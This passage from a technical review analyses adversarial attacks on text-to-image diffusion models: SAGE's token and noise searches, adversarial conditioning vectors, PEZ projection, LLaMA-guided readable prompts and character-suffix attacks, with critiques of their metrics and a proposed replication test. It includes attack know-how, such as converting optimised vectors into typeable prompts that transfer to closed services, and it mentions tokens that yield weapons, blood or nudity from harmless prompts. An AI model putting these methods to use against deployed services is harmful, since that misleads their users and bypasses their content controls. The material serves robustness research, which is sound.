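Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the whole generation process, which turns the starting noise $z$ and the text into an image, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the total probability that a set of classifiers gives to the named object. The step size $\alpha$ is 0.001. The factor $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1, which Liu and colleagues added because steps of varying length kept the search from getting stuck. The search runs for at most 250 iterations and keeps every entry of $v$ between −2.5 and 2.5.

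The limit has no effect with these settings, because an entry that starts at zero and moves by at most 0.001 per iteration can reach only 0.25 after 250 iterations. It would matter with the step size of 0.05 that SAGE's other two searches use, so the printed step size may be a mistake.

An appendix defines $\mathcal{D}$ as the sum of $1-2P_i$ over the classifiers, where $P_i$ is the probability that classifier $i$ assigns to the named object. This sum rises as the cat disappears, so the minus sign in $\mathcal{L}_c$ would make the update bring the cat back. An implementation can correct this either by summing the probabilities themselves, as the main text does, or by dropping the minus sign.

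It is less clear where the embedding enters the model. Liu and colleagues use "token embedding" for the text encoder's output, and their pseudocode for the readable-prompt search joins the new entries to a prompt the encoder has already processed. On that reading, $v$ is an extra row of the conditioning vector, so it cannot alter the rows for the other words or be shared as an ordinary Textual Inversion file.

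SAGE keeps the starting noise $z$ fixed throughout a search, whereas Tang and colleagues draw fresh noise at every iteration when they optimise a conditioning vector. A SAGE token could therefore work only for that $z$, so Liu and colleagues test each token on 100 new noise samples.

To make the model draw a chosen wrong object, the attack adds two terms to the objective. One rewards a high classifier probability for the target object, and the other rewards CLIP similarity between the generated image and the caption "A photo of a [target]".

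### Why one classifier is a poor judge

The gradient runs back through the classifier before it reaches the generator, so the search can exploit faults in either. Classifiers have many faults, and small changes to pixels can make one miss an obvious cat. A token that gives the cat slightly odd fur may therefore satisfy the objective even though the generator still produces a cat. Liu and colleagues found that most images with a high attack score did contain the object and had been misclassified.

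To address this, they made the search fool several different models at once. The set includes a vision transformer, the object detector Detectron2, and DAT, a classifier that did well on ImageNet-C, a collection of blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs. Even together, the models failed on images with drastic changes of style and remained sensitive to adversarial noise. Liu and colleagues therefore trained another classifier on edge maps, which are line drawings that an algorithm extracts from photographs. An edge map contains no colour and little texture, so this classifier has to recognise objects by their shape.

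They compared SAGE with and without the edge-based classifier in 40 repeats on Stable Diffusion v2.1. Human inspection confirmed a real failure of the generator in 13 of 40 cases (32.5%) without the classifier and 31 of 40 (77.5%) with it. The sample is small, but a gap of 18 is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the other nine cases with the classifier, the search had still found a weakness in the judges.

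SAGE also searches for starting noise. When Liu and colleagues gave this search a target class, it found distorted images that people could not make sense of, but that both a standard and a robust classifier assigned to that class with high confidence. For example, the classifiers labelled a white texture with black spots as a Dalmatian. A classifier's confidence is therefore poor evidence that an image is meaningful.

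### How often the search succeeds

The main experiment used 20 common categories, including cats, cars, chairs and laptops, with 512 repeats. For each optimised token, Liu and colleagues generated 100 images from random starting noise. A search counted as successful if more than 80% of the images failed to show the named object. For readable prompts, the threshold was 10%. Three evaluators rated how well each image matched the prompt on a scale of 1 to 5, and images averaging 3 or more counted as correct.

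| Model | Method | Success, by classifiers | Success, by people | Failing images per successful token, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | SAGE | 100% | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | Random embeddings | 0% | 0% | |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 100% | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| DeepFloyd | Random embeddings | 0% | 0% | |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 100% | 88.0% | 94.7% |

The random embeddings are a control, which Tang and colleagues' pictures lack. If the random embeddings were about as large as the optimised ones, the fact that none of them succeeded shows that the direction of the change matters, and that an unfamiliar token alone does not make the model leave out the cat.

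The 80% threshold is demanding, but many tokens only narrowly met it. On DeepFloyd, the successful tokens spoiled an average of 82.5% of images. If the human count decided success, each of these tokens spoiled at least 80%, so at most a quarter of them can have spoiled 90% or more. A 90% threshold would then have cut DeepFloyd's success rate from 84.2% to about 21% or less. By the same reasoning, up to two thirds of the successful tokens on Stable Diffusion v2.1 could have met the higher threshold, as could all of those on GLIDE.

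GLIDE, however, often misses the object without any attack. Liu and colleagues picked five categories that SAGE had found easy to disrupt, including umbrellas and unicycles, and generated 25,000 images from plain prompts with random starting noise. GLIDE failed to show the object in 50.5% of them, Stable Diffusion v1.5 in 9.2% and v2.1 in 2.7%. The main experiment used mostly different categories, so one cannot subtract these rates from its results. They do suggest that a token needs to cause fewer additional failures on GLIDE than on v2.1 to reach the same failure rate.

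### One token for many prompts

Some optimised tokens also work in prompts other than the one they were optimised on. Liu and colleagues show tokens that make the model draw the same target even when the prompt describes a different object or has a different sentence structure. Other tokens produce weapons, blood or nudity from a harmless prompt. However, Liu and colleagues only give examples of these universal tokens, and don't report how many tokens have the property or how many prompts each one overrides.

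An optimised token overrides the rest of the prompt more strongly than an ordinary word does. Adding "car" to "A photo of a cat" usually gives a picture with both a cat and a car, while an optimised token can remove the cat. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model giving too much weight to nouns and to the last word of a prompt.

They also argue that the attack acts on the image-generating process and not on how the text encoder encodes the prompt's meaning. In one example, CLIP rated the prompt with the added token as closer to "A photo of a cat" (0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546), yet the diffusion model always generated a car. This evidence is weaker than it looks because CLIP compares texts through a single summary vector, while the denoising network takes in every row of the conditioning vector. A token could barely change the summary vector and still supply one row that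 dominates cross-attention.

*CAHS-Attack* (2025) instead attributes Stable Diffusion's fragility to the CLIP text encoder. Its attack uses a gradient-free tree search to find characters to append to prompts. SAGE's results on DeepFloyd suggest that CLIP cannot be the whole explanation, since replacing it with T5-XXL left the success rate almost unchanged. The two attacks may well exploit different weaknesses, because typed characters can affect the picture only through the encoder, while an optimised embedding can take values that no typed text produces.

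An experiment with ordinary words supports the view that objects compete inside the denoising network. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, also optimise against a classifier, in their case CLIP, by adding or replacing words while keeping the noun for the desired object. They report success rates of 91.1% on short prompts and 81.2% on long ones. In one example, replacing "peak" with "peafowl" in a prompt about a mountain made the mountain disappear. When they encoded a mountain prompt and a peafowl prompt separately, so that the encoder could not mix them, and then joined the two outputs, the mountain was still almost entirely missing.

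They explain this by saying that some objects take shape sooner during generation, and that the first to form an outline takes over the picture. Objects with similar outlines can also merge. A prompt for a silver salmon and a feather produced a feather in the shape of a salmon. Starting with a salmon prompt and switching to a feather prompt after the first few steps had the same result.

### A wrong picture or no picture

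Liu and colleagues say their tokens produce images that show only the target object. A sharp picture of a car would look normal to someone who did not know the prompt. Tang and colleagues' adversarial prompt vectors instead produce pictures of nothing recognisable. SAGE's success rates do not measure this difference, because a clear car and a grey smear both count as failures to draw a cat. The claim that the tokens' pictures are mostly clear rests on the published examples and on Liu and colleagues' description.

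For targeted tokens, the objective partly explains why the pictures are clear, since its extra terms reward an image that resembles the target. The basic objective does not explain it, because it only penalises the presence of a cat, and a smeared image satisfies it as well as a picture of a car does. SAGE shows this with a search that keeps the text fixed and lowers the same classifier score by altering the starting noise, the random array from which generation begins. This search often produces distorted images. To find natural-looking pictures without the object, Liu and colleagues had to add another classifier that tells distorted images from natural ones.

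The amount of text that changes probably matters too. SAGE adds one token and leaves "A photo of a cat" in place, so much of the conditioning vector still describes an ordinary photograph. Tang and colleagues change all 77 rows without any limit. Two experiments that neither paper includes would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the size of the change. One would raise the denoising error by optimising a single token embedding, and the other would lower the classifier score by optimising the whole conditioning vector.

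The search for starting noise adds a change $d_z$ to a random array, with every entry of $d_z$ between −1 and 1, and runs for up to 500 iterations. On Stable Diffusion v2.1, people confirmed 80.7% of the failures it found, compared with 12.5% for standard PGD. Liu and colleagues also used statistical tests to check whether the altered arrays still resembled Gaussian noise. The tests flagged 12.7% of SAGE's arrays as unusual and 75.0% of PGD's.

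These tests measure the distribution of the values, regardless of their arrangement. Sorting an array of Gaussian noise from smallest to largest would not change the results, even though the sorted array is clearly not random noise. SAGE's arrays may therefore contain patterns that the tests cannot detect.

Liu and colleagues also report that each distorted image lies in a connected region of similar failures, and that some regions spoil the picture whatever the prompt. They say a random draw has a non-zero chance of landing in one, but that chance may be negligible. The starting noise for a 512 × 512 image in Stable Diffusion v1.5 has 16,384 entries, and a region that covered 90% of the probability for each entry would contain only about $10^{-750}$ of the total probability. They also say that ordinary random sampling produces such distorted images, although they give no rate. A meaningless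 picture therefore does not prove that someone tampered with the text.

### What the gradient costs

Each iteration of a search against an image classifier runs the whole sampler, which calls the network dozens of times, whereas raising the denoising error takes one forward and one backward pass per iteration. The attacker cannot reuse the early sampling steps from the previous iteration, because the token influences every step.

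Backpropagation also adds a memory problem. To pass a gradient back through the sampler, the software must keep the intermediate results of every step or recompute them later (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025, *You Only Look One Step*). Fifty steps produce about 50 times as many intermediate results as computing the denoising error. Liu and colleagues had to switch to 16-bit arithmetic and freeze the model's parameters to run standard PGD on the starting noise on a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

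The gradient itself can also fade. If the sampler moves from $z_N$ to $z_0$, the effect of the starting noise on the result is a product of $N$ factors, while the effect of the token embedding is a sum:

$$\frac{dz_0}{dz_N} = \prod_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\partial z_{j-1}}{\partial z_j}, \qquad \frac{dz_0}{dv} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}\frac{\partial z_{j-1}}{\partial z_j}\right)\frac{\partial z_{n-1}}{\partial v}$$

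The last factor in the sum is the direct effect of $v$ on a single step. Suppose each step shrinks the gradient to 90% of its size. After 50 steps, the gradient for the starting noise is only about 0.5% of its original size. But the embedding enters at every step, so its gradient also includes contributions from the final steps, which have hardly shrunk.

SAGE uses a shortcut for each search. For the starting noise, it mixes a little of the change $d_z$ into a later latent, giving $0.9\,z_t + 0.1\,d_z$, so that the gradient has a shorter path. It removes this link after the search. For the token embedding, it takes the gradient from denoising step 5. Liu and colleagues count steps down towards the finished image, so this seems to mean that only the last few steps contribute to the gradient. Those steps mostly affect detail, so the gradient is a rough guide to how the token affects the layout,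 but the success rates suggest that it is good enough.

Dou and colleagues go further and keep the intermediate results of only one step, which reduces computation by about 90% compared with full backpropagation. They demonstrate the method on starting noise and network weights, and treat prompt embeddings as another case it covers.

The following counts of passes through the denoising network are for a 50-step sampler without classifier-free guidance, which would roughly double the work of sampling.

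| Objective | Iterations | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising error at one timestep | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Classifier, gradient through all steps | 250 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Classifier, gradient through the last five steps | 250 | 12,500 | 1,250 |
| Classifier, gradient through one step | 250 | 12,500 | 250 |

The shortcuts save memory and backward passes, but the attacker still has to generate 250 images.

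*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses a gradient-based search that runs a single denoising step and gives the network's internal features to a small classifier, which predicts an attribute such as male or female. The search then adjusts a few token embeddings until the classifier predicts the attribute that the user chose. Each iteration takes about as much computation as an iteration of an attack that raises the denoising error, but someone must first train the classifier on those features, and it predicts the attribute from an unfinished image.

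### Newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated SAGE's token search on a newer model, and research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly addressed related problems. The nearest attempt is *Investigating the Invertibility of Multimodal Latent Spaces* (Park, 2025). Park optimised the text input of FLUX.1-dev, a transformer-based model with 12 billion parameters, to match a given picture, without using a classifier. To reduce computation, Park compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, generated 256 × 256 images in one step and allowed only ten tokens. This shows that gradients can reach the text input of a much larger model, but not that a single token could override its prompts.

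*Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) optimises a suffix to push the text encoder's output away from that of the original prompt, and stops when a separate system detects that the content of the generated image has changed. No gradient passes through that system, so the search cannot directly exploit its faults. Such exploitation was SAGE's main difficulty with classifiers.

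Tests with typed prompts show that newer models still draw the wrong thing. *MMDT* (2025), a safety benchmark, collected adversarial prompts by attacking open models and tried them on others. The best model, Flux, averaged 61.60% accuracy. *FineGRAIN* (2025) tests models including Flux-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with handwritten prompts for 27 kinds of failure that a user might run into by accident. Neither result shows how an optimised embedding would perform. Some recent models generate an image in one to four steps, so full backpropagation would be practical and the experiment would take much less compute than it did on Stable Diffusion v2.1.

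## How many iterations are needed, and how to judge that an image is meaningless

Tang and colleagues show the effect of adversarial prompt vectors in a single figure. They started from the prompt "A photo of a woman", optimised the conditioning vector to raise the denoising error, and saved it after 10, 50, 100 and 500 iterations. They then generated images with the original vector and each saved one, once from random noise and once from noise obtained by inverting an existing image. They report that 10 iterations were enough to stop the model from generating meaningful images. More iterations removed more of the original structure and texture, and the effect was stable at 500, the number they used for the vectors in their main experiments.

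Ten is the smallest number of iterations in the figure, so fewer might also be enough. The claim of stability is hard to check because the figure shows no results between 100 and 500 iterations or after 500.

Running 500 iterations adds little to the computation needed to protect photographs. The second stage of the method computes gradients at 25 timesteps in each of 300 rounds, or 7,500 in all, so the text stage's 500 iterations add about 7%. Tang and colleagues don't report whether a vector from ten iterations would protect photographs as well as one from 500.

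### What eight pictures can show

The figure shows eight examples of pictures made with adversarial vectors, two for each number of iterations, all from one prompt. Tang and colleagues give no failure rate, do not repeat the experiment with other prompts or random seeds, and include no random control.

Two failures in two pictures are weak evidence of how often a vector works. If its true failure rate were only 22%, two randomly chosen pictures would both fail about 5% of the time. The pictures may also not have been chosen at random, since researchers usually pick clear examples for a figure.

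In the journal version, Ye and colleagues instead write that after ten iterations the model can no longer generate images "with the initial meaning" (translated from Chinese), which could also describe a sharp picture of something else. Neither version defines its term. Both report that later iterations removed more of the original structure, so some of it presumably survived the first ten. Viewers might disagree about whether a smeared picture that still has the outline of a woman is meaningless.

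The pictures from inverted noise are a somewhat different test, because this noise retains much of the source image's layout and the vector has to override it. The right baseline is the picture that the original prompt produces from the same noise, which the figure includes, not the source image. Even without an attack, plain DDIM inversion failed to reproduce the input photographs in *Negative-prompt Inversion*'s experiments.

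### Why the number ten does not carry over

As calculated earlier, the step size Tang and colleagues report would barely change the vector in ten iterations. Repeating the experiment with a different step size may take anywhere from two iterations to two thousand.

The guidance scale also matters, because guidance magnifies the effect of an altered vector. A vector saved after ten iterations could ruin pictures at a scale of 7.5 but leave them recognisable at 5. Tang and colleagues do not give the scale they used for the figure.

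Researchers have used very different numbers of iterations even for the same task, Textual Inversion. Gal and colleagues used 5,000 steps and noted that some subjects did better with fewer steps or a higher learning rate. *P+* (2023) also used 5,000 steps but found that a lower learning rate worked better on Stable Diffusion. *Comparison Reveals Commonality* (2025) used 3,000 steps on Stable Diffusion v1.5. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) used 500 steps on SDXL and 1,000 on SANA, another text-to-image model.

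| Source | What changes | Goal | Iterations | Step size or learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Conditioning vector | Raise the denoising error | 500 | 0.005, if the printed rate applies |
| Liu and colleagues | One added token | Remove the named object | At most 250 | 0.001 |
| Liu and colleagues | Readable prompt | Remove the named object | At most 100 per word | 0.05 |
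| Liu and colleagues | Starting noise | Remove the named object | At most 500 | 0.05 |
| Gal and colleagues | One token embedding | Lower the denoising error | 5,000 | 0.04 |
| *P+* | One token embedding | Lower the denoising error | 5,000 | 0.005 |
| *Comparison Reveals Commonality* | Token embedding | Lower the denoising error | 3,000 | 0.0005 |
| *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, baseline on SDXL | Token embedding | Lower the denoising error | 500 | 0.005, before scaling |

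The iteration counts in the table are not directly comparable, so they do not show that damaging a picture takes a tenth as many iterations as learning a subject. An attack needs much less precision than a reconstruction, and the amount of work per iteration also differs. Each SAGE iteration generates a whole image, and the SAGE counts are upper limits rather than typical values. Gal and colleagues appear to have used eight noisy images per step, or 40,000 over the whole run. The SDXL experiments used four per step, or 2,000 in all.

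The same step size can also have a different effect depending on what is being optimised. Entries of a token embedding in Stable Diffusion v1.5 are typically around 0.01 in size, while entries of the conditioning vector are around 1, so a change of 0.005 is large for the token embedding but tiny for the conditioning vector. Attacks also use different optimisers. *Comparison Reveals Commonality*, for example, uses AdamW, which adapts the step for each entry.

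*P+* also ran ordinary Textual Inversion for only 500 steps and found that the images matched their prompts better. It attributes this to the shorter run keeping the embedding closer to those the model normally receives. Long optimisation can therefore make the model follow the rest of a prompt less closely, even when the aim is a good picture. Some of the damage after 500 iterations of an attack may likewise come from how far the vector has moved, regardless of direction.

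A useful report would give the distance the vector has moved, divided by the length of the starting vector, and the denoising error on photographs and noise that the optimisation did not use. Other researchers could compare both numbers across step sizes and, with more caution, across models.

### Measuring failure

It is also difficult to judge which images have failed. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method for protecting photographs from customisation, counts any of three outcomes as a success: very poor image quality, no recognisable person, or the wrong person. The paper adds that no single measure covers even poor image quality. A clear portrait of the wrong person is a good outcome for someone protecting a photograph, but it is not a meaningless image.

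Tang and colleagues use the first five measures below to evaluate images from customised models, but not to evaluate the pictures that demonstrate the adversarial vectors.

| Measure | What it calculates | Value that suggests failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection failure rate (FDFR) | Share of images in which the RetinaFace detector finds no face | High |
| Identity score matching (ISM) | Similarity between a detected face and the average of a person's real photographs, according to the ArcFace recogniser | Low |
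| SER-FIQ | Consistency of a face recogniser's output when random parts of its network are switched off | Low |
| BRISQUE | Departure of local brightness patterns from those of natural photographs | High |
| FID | Distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images | High |
| CLIP score | Similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and its prompt | Low |
| Human judgement | People's ratings or descriptions of an image | Depends on the question |

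The face detection failure rate (FDFR) cannot distinguish a grey smear from a sharp photograph of an empty street. It also needs a baseline, because detectors miss some faces in good images. When Tang and colleagues customised a model on unprotected photographs and prompted it for the person in front of the Eiffel Tower, the detector found no face in 13% of images for one set of people and 23% for another, probably because the faces were small.

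ISM compares two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Tang and colleagues call ISM a distance, but they treat low values as a success for the attack and report 0.72 to 0.77 for unprotected portraits, so it must be a similarity. It covers only images with a detected face. If an attack removes 95 faces out of 100, ISM is averaged over the other five, and if it removes them all, ISM is undefined, which Ye and colleagues report as "None". The measure also needs a particular person to compare with, and the prompt "A photo of a woman" doesn't specify one. A tester could compare with the face that the original vector produces from the same starting noise.

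SER-FIQ (printed as "SER-FQA" in the conference paper) estimates how useful a face image is for recognition. Sunglasses or a turned head can lower the score of a good portrait. None of the three face measures applies to images without faces, such as a picture of a castle, and Ye and colleagues dropped them when they tested paintings.

BRISQUE measures distortions such as blur and noise without using a reference image or assessing what the picture shows, so a sharp picture of the wrong object can score well. The score can improve as an attack succeeds. In one of Tang and colleagues' comparisons, an earlier protection method called AdvDM raised the face detection failure rate (FDFR) from 0% to 67%, yet BRISQUE fell from 27.35 to 14.41, and a lower score normally means better quality. Changing the prompt from "a photo" to "a dslr portrait" lowered the score for unprotected images even more,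 from 27.35 to 2.79.

**FID.** A neural network turns every image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features in two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID gives one number for a whole set, so it cannot identify which individual images failed. The usual version uses 2,048 features, so estimating the covariance well takes thousands of images, and small sets tend to give inflated values. A change of scene also raises FID. For one set of people, images generated from unprotected photographs scored 139 with the plain photo prompt and 412 with the Eiffel Tower prompt.

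A low CLIP score means that the image doesn't fit the prompt, which is true of both a meaningless smear and a clear picture of something else. The CLIP similarity that Liu and colleagues report for their tokens compares two prompts, so it doesn't evaluate the image.

**Human judgement.** People can recognise a meaningless picture directly if asked the right question. Liu and colleagues drew the three raters for each image at random from seven master's and doctoral students, and agreement was good. For 76.2% of images, the variance of the three scores was at most 0.222, meaning that all three were equal or one differed by a single point. But the lowest score meant only that the picture had no content related to the prompt, so it did not distinguish meaningless pictures from meaningful but unrelated ones. Raters in a study of meaningless images need to say what a picture shows before they judge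 whether it fits the prompt.

### A proposed test

The proposed test below would measure how many iterations an attack needs under stated conditions. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran it.

1. Fix the model, sampler, number of sampling steps and guidance scale. Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 50 DDIM steps and a scale of 7.5 would be a reasonable choice. Record the update rule, including exactly how it normalises the gradient.
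2. Choose 20 prompts, half of them about people and half about animals, objects and places. Collect four photographs for each prompt, since the attack needs images on which to raise the error.
3. Run the attack once for each prompt and save the vector after 1, 5, 10, 50, 100 and 500 iterations, together with its distance from the starting vector.
4. Make a control for every saved vector. Take the change from the starting vector, shuffle its 59,136 entries, give each a random sign and add the result to the starting vector. The control has moved exactly as far, with entries of the same sizes, but in a random direction.
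5. Fix five random seeds that played no part in the optimisation. For each prompt, use them to generate images with the original vector, the six adversarial vectors and the six controls.
6. Mix all the images and show each to three people who do not know how it was made. Ask them to name the main subject, then show them the prompt and ask whether the picture fits it.

An image counts as meaningless if at least two of the three people cannot name a subject. The test produces 1,300 images and 3,900 sets of answers. Rating the images takes most of the effort, because the optimisation needs only 10,000 forward and backward passes through the network. The automatic measures can be reported alongside the answers, with the original vector's score next to each result and FDFR included only for prompts about people.

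The tester should write down the stopping rule before generating anything. One possible rule is to report the smallest number of iterations at which at least 90 of the 100 adversarial images are meaningless and fewer than 20 of the controls are. The rule should also require the next checkpoint to pass, because six checkpoints otherwise give the attack six chances to pass by luck. If the attack first passes at 500 iterations, the tester would need a further checkpoint, perhaps at 1,000, which would also test the claim that the effect is stable by 500.

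Even with 100 images, the failure rate is uncertain. If every image were independent, 90 failures would give a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94%. But the five images for a prompt share one vector and may all fail together. If the five always had the same outcome, there would be only 20 independent observations, and 18 failures out of 20 give an interval of about 70% to 97%. Adding prompts therefore improves the estimate more than adding seeds.

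The results table would have one row for each checkpoint and would show the share of meaningless images for the adversarial vectors and for the controls, along with the share of images that people can name but that do not fit the prompt. The main patterns would have these readings:

| Adversarial vectors | Controls | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly meaningless | Mostly recognisable and fitting the prompt | The direction found by the gradient causes the damage |
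| Mostly meaningless | Mostly meaningless | A change of this size is enough, whatever its direction |
| Mostly recognisable but not fitting the prompt | Mostly recognisable and fitting the prompt | The attack changes the subject without making the picture meaningless |
| Mostly recognisable and fitting the prompt | Mostly recognisable and fitting the prompt | The attack needs more iterations or larger steps |
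| Meaningless for people, recognisable for other subjects | Mostly recognisable and fitting the prompt | The result holds for portraits only |

The original claim about ten iterations holds only if the row for ten shows the first pattern. Under the journal's wording, the third pattern would also be consistent with the claim. If many images made with the original vectors are meaningless too, the prompts or sampler settings are unsuitable, and the tester should replace them before reading the other columns. Repeating the generation step at a guidance scale of 5, with the same saved vectors and seeds, would show how much of the count depends on guidance.

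## Turning an adversarial vector back into words

Someone attacking a model through a web page has to type the attack, but an optimised vector usually matches no typeable prompt. Stable Diffusion v1.5 has a dictionary of 49,408 tokens and room for 75 of them between the start and end markers, which allows about $10^{352}$ prompts. The 59,136 numbers of a conditioning vector have about $10^{285{,}000}$ possible combinations even in 16-bit arithmetic. Real prompts therefore occupy almost none of the space that the optimiser searches, and raising the denoising error does not keep the search near them. The embeddings that Liu and colleagues optimised in SAGE were also usually far from those of real words.

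Tang and colleagues don't need to turn the vector back into words, because they insert it into their own copy of the model and use it to compute changes to photographs. But an attacker who can only enter text needs a string of characters that does similar damage once the service encodes it.

### Projecting onto the nearest token

The simplest conversion replaces each optimised token embedding $v$ with the closest embedding in the dictionary $E$:

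$$\mathrm{Proj}(v) = \arg\min_{e\in E}\lVert v-e\rVert_2$$

Replacing the vector with the nearest token only once, after the optimisation has finished, often loses the effect. The optimiser found a point with a high score, but the nearest token may be some distance from that point and isn't guaranteed to score well.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) introduced PEZ, a method that projects at every iteration. It keeps a continuous vector $P$ in the background and measures the gradient at the nearest real tokens, $P'$. It then applies that gradient to $P$. For an attack that raises a score $L$, the update is

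$$P' = \mathrm{Proj}(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P + \eta\,\nabla_{P'} L(P')$$

A toy dictionary with two tokens, at 0 and 2 on a line, shows the difference. Let the score be $L(v) = v + \sin(\pi v)$, which is 0 at the first token and 2 at the second, with a peak between them at $v \approx 0.60$. Both searches start at 0 with a step size of 0.1.

| Steps taken | Free search: $v$ | Score at $v$ | PEZ: $P$ | Nearest token | Score at that token |
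|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.38 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 1.24 | 2 | 2 |

The free search stops at the peak between the tokens, and projecting its result gives token 0, where it began. PEZ applies the gradient at token 0 to $P$ three times, until $P$ is closer to token 2. It has to keep the unprojected $P$ between steps, because a search that restarted from the projected token each time would move to 0.41, return to 0 and never get further.

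PEZ can also jump to a worse token, because a gradient is reliable only near the point where it is computed. It is therefore sensible to record the best tokens found so far. The final string also needs checking, since the tokeniser may split it into different tokens from those PEZ optimised.

*A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) lists PEZ among the methods for closed models that give no access to gradients. But PEZ needs gradients at every step, so an attacker has to run it on an open model and then type the resulting string into the closed one.

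Projection works on token embeddings because they can be compared against a dictionary. No such dictionary exists for the rows of a conditioning vector, since each row also depends on the surrounding words. Turning such a vector into text requires a search for tokens that the encoder maps close to it. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tried an easier version of this problem. They encoded 100 real captions with CLIP, kept only the single summary vector for each, and ran the PEZ optimisation for 3,000 iterations to recover the text. With the encoder that Stable Diffusion v1.5 uses, the recovered strings contained 34.4% of the original words, in any order, even though the encodings of the original and recovered text had an average similarity of 0.89.

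An adversarial vector may have no matching text, unlike these vectors, which came from captions. The high similarity is still somewhat encouraging for an attacker, because it shows that quite different strings can have nearly the same summary vector.

Du and colleagues avoid projection by optimising weights over the whole dictionary for each word they may change. Their attack replaces the word with the weighted average of all token embeddings, and Gumbel-softmax adds randomness and pushes the weights towards a single token. One penalty discourages text to which a language model assigns low probability, and another discourages changes of meaning. After the search, the attack draws complete prompts from the learned weights, generates an image from each and keeps the prompts whose images the classifier mislabels. They report that several prompts found on Stable Diffusion also worked on the closed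 models DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, where an optimised vector could not have been entered.

### Readable prompts from a language model

SAGE searches for readable prompts by building them one word at a time, using gradients to choose among words that a language model proposes.

1. LLaMA 7B, a language model, proposes at least 100 words that could follow the prompt so far, such as "A photo of a cat". The text encoder converts each candidate into an embedding.
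2. The search creates embeddings for two unknown words, $x$ and $y$, with random values in the range that the candidates cover.
3. For up to 100 iterations, it changes both embeddings to lower the classifiers' score for the cat, while keeping $x$ close to its nearest candidate.
4. It adds the candidate closest to $x$ to the prompt, discards $y$ and starts again with the longer prompt. It stops after ten words or at the end of a sentence.

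The second unknown word lets the search plan ahead. A word may do little by itself but make the next word much more damaging. The objective in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\mathcal{D}\big(\mathcal{G}(z,\tau)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}(\tau_x,\tau_{c_n})$$

where $\tau$ holds the embeddings, $c_n$ is the nearest candidate, $\mathcal{S}$ is cosine similarity and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The published pseudocode then picks the candidate with the smallest $\mathcal{S}$. The closest candidate has the largest similarity, so an implementation should take the maximum.

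On Stable Diffusion v2.1, the human-verified success rate fell from 87.5% for free embeddings to 59.8% for readable prompts. However, a free embedding had to spoil more than 80% of its images to count as a success, while a readable prompt had to spoil only more than 10%. Liu and colleagues loosened the threshold for prompts because the classifiers cannot detect mistakes in actions or viewpoints. They had noticed that when the object is missing from a few of a prompt's images, many of the others also miss the prompt's main idea.

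The published averages limit how many readable prompts could have met the stricter threshold. On v2.1, the successful prompts spoiled 67.5% of their images on average, and each spoiled at least 10%. If a share $q$ of them spoiled 80% or more, the average would be at least $0.8q + 0.1(1-q)$, so $q$ is at most 82%. This means at most 49% of all searches produced a prompt that met the stricter threshold, and the true figure may be much lower.

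| Model | Free embeddings, 80% threshold | Readable prompts, 10% threshold | Readable prompts, most that could reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 87.5% | 59.8% | 49% |
| DeepFloyd | 84.2% | 52.1% | 38% |
| GLIDE | 88.0% | 70.7% | 67% |

The gap on v2.1 is therefore at least 38 percentage points, compared with 28 in the published figures. GLIDE's 70.7% is hard to interpret because GLIDE often fails to generate the object named in a plain prompt and could pass a 10% threshold without any attack.

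For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran a greedy search that tries every word LLaMA proposes and keeps the one with the lowest classifier score. It succeeded in only 6.4% of cases on v2.1. SAGE's use of the gradient probably explains much of the difference, but the greedy search also used only one classifier, while SAGE used several.

The choice of language model mostly affects readability. In a separate test with 256 repeats, GPT-2 led to slightly more failures than LLaMA (60.5% against 58.6%) when the evaluators ignored whether the prompt made sense. When they rejected unintelligible prompts, the failure rate fell to 48.0% with GPT-2 and 56.3% with LLaMA.

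Some of the prompts work because the model misreads them. Stable Diffusion v2.1 left the cat out of 97% of its images for "A photo of a cat fighting fish" because it read "fighting fish" as the name of a fish. Stable Diffusion v1.5, GLIDE and DeepFloyd did not misread it. Replacing "chasing" with "playing with" in a prompt about a cat and dogs cut the failure rate from 66% to 29%.

A better text encoder seems to help with relations between words. For prompts in which a noun and a verb can be confused, such as "a cat drawing a flower", the average failure rate was 90.4% on v2.1 and 26.5% on DeepFloyd, which uses a T5-XXL encoder. The difference was smaller for unusual actions, with 66.3% on v2.1 and 50.1% on DeepFloyd, which often drew the right animals with distorted bodies.

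### Five added characters

An attacker who doesn't care about readability can search for characters directly. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, append a five-character word to the prompt and choose it to push the text encoder's output away from the original:

$$\min_{x'}\; \cos\big(\tau(x),\,\tau(x')\big)$$

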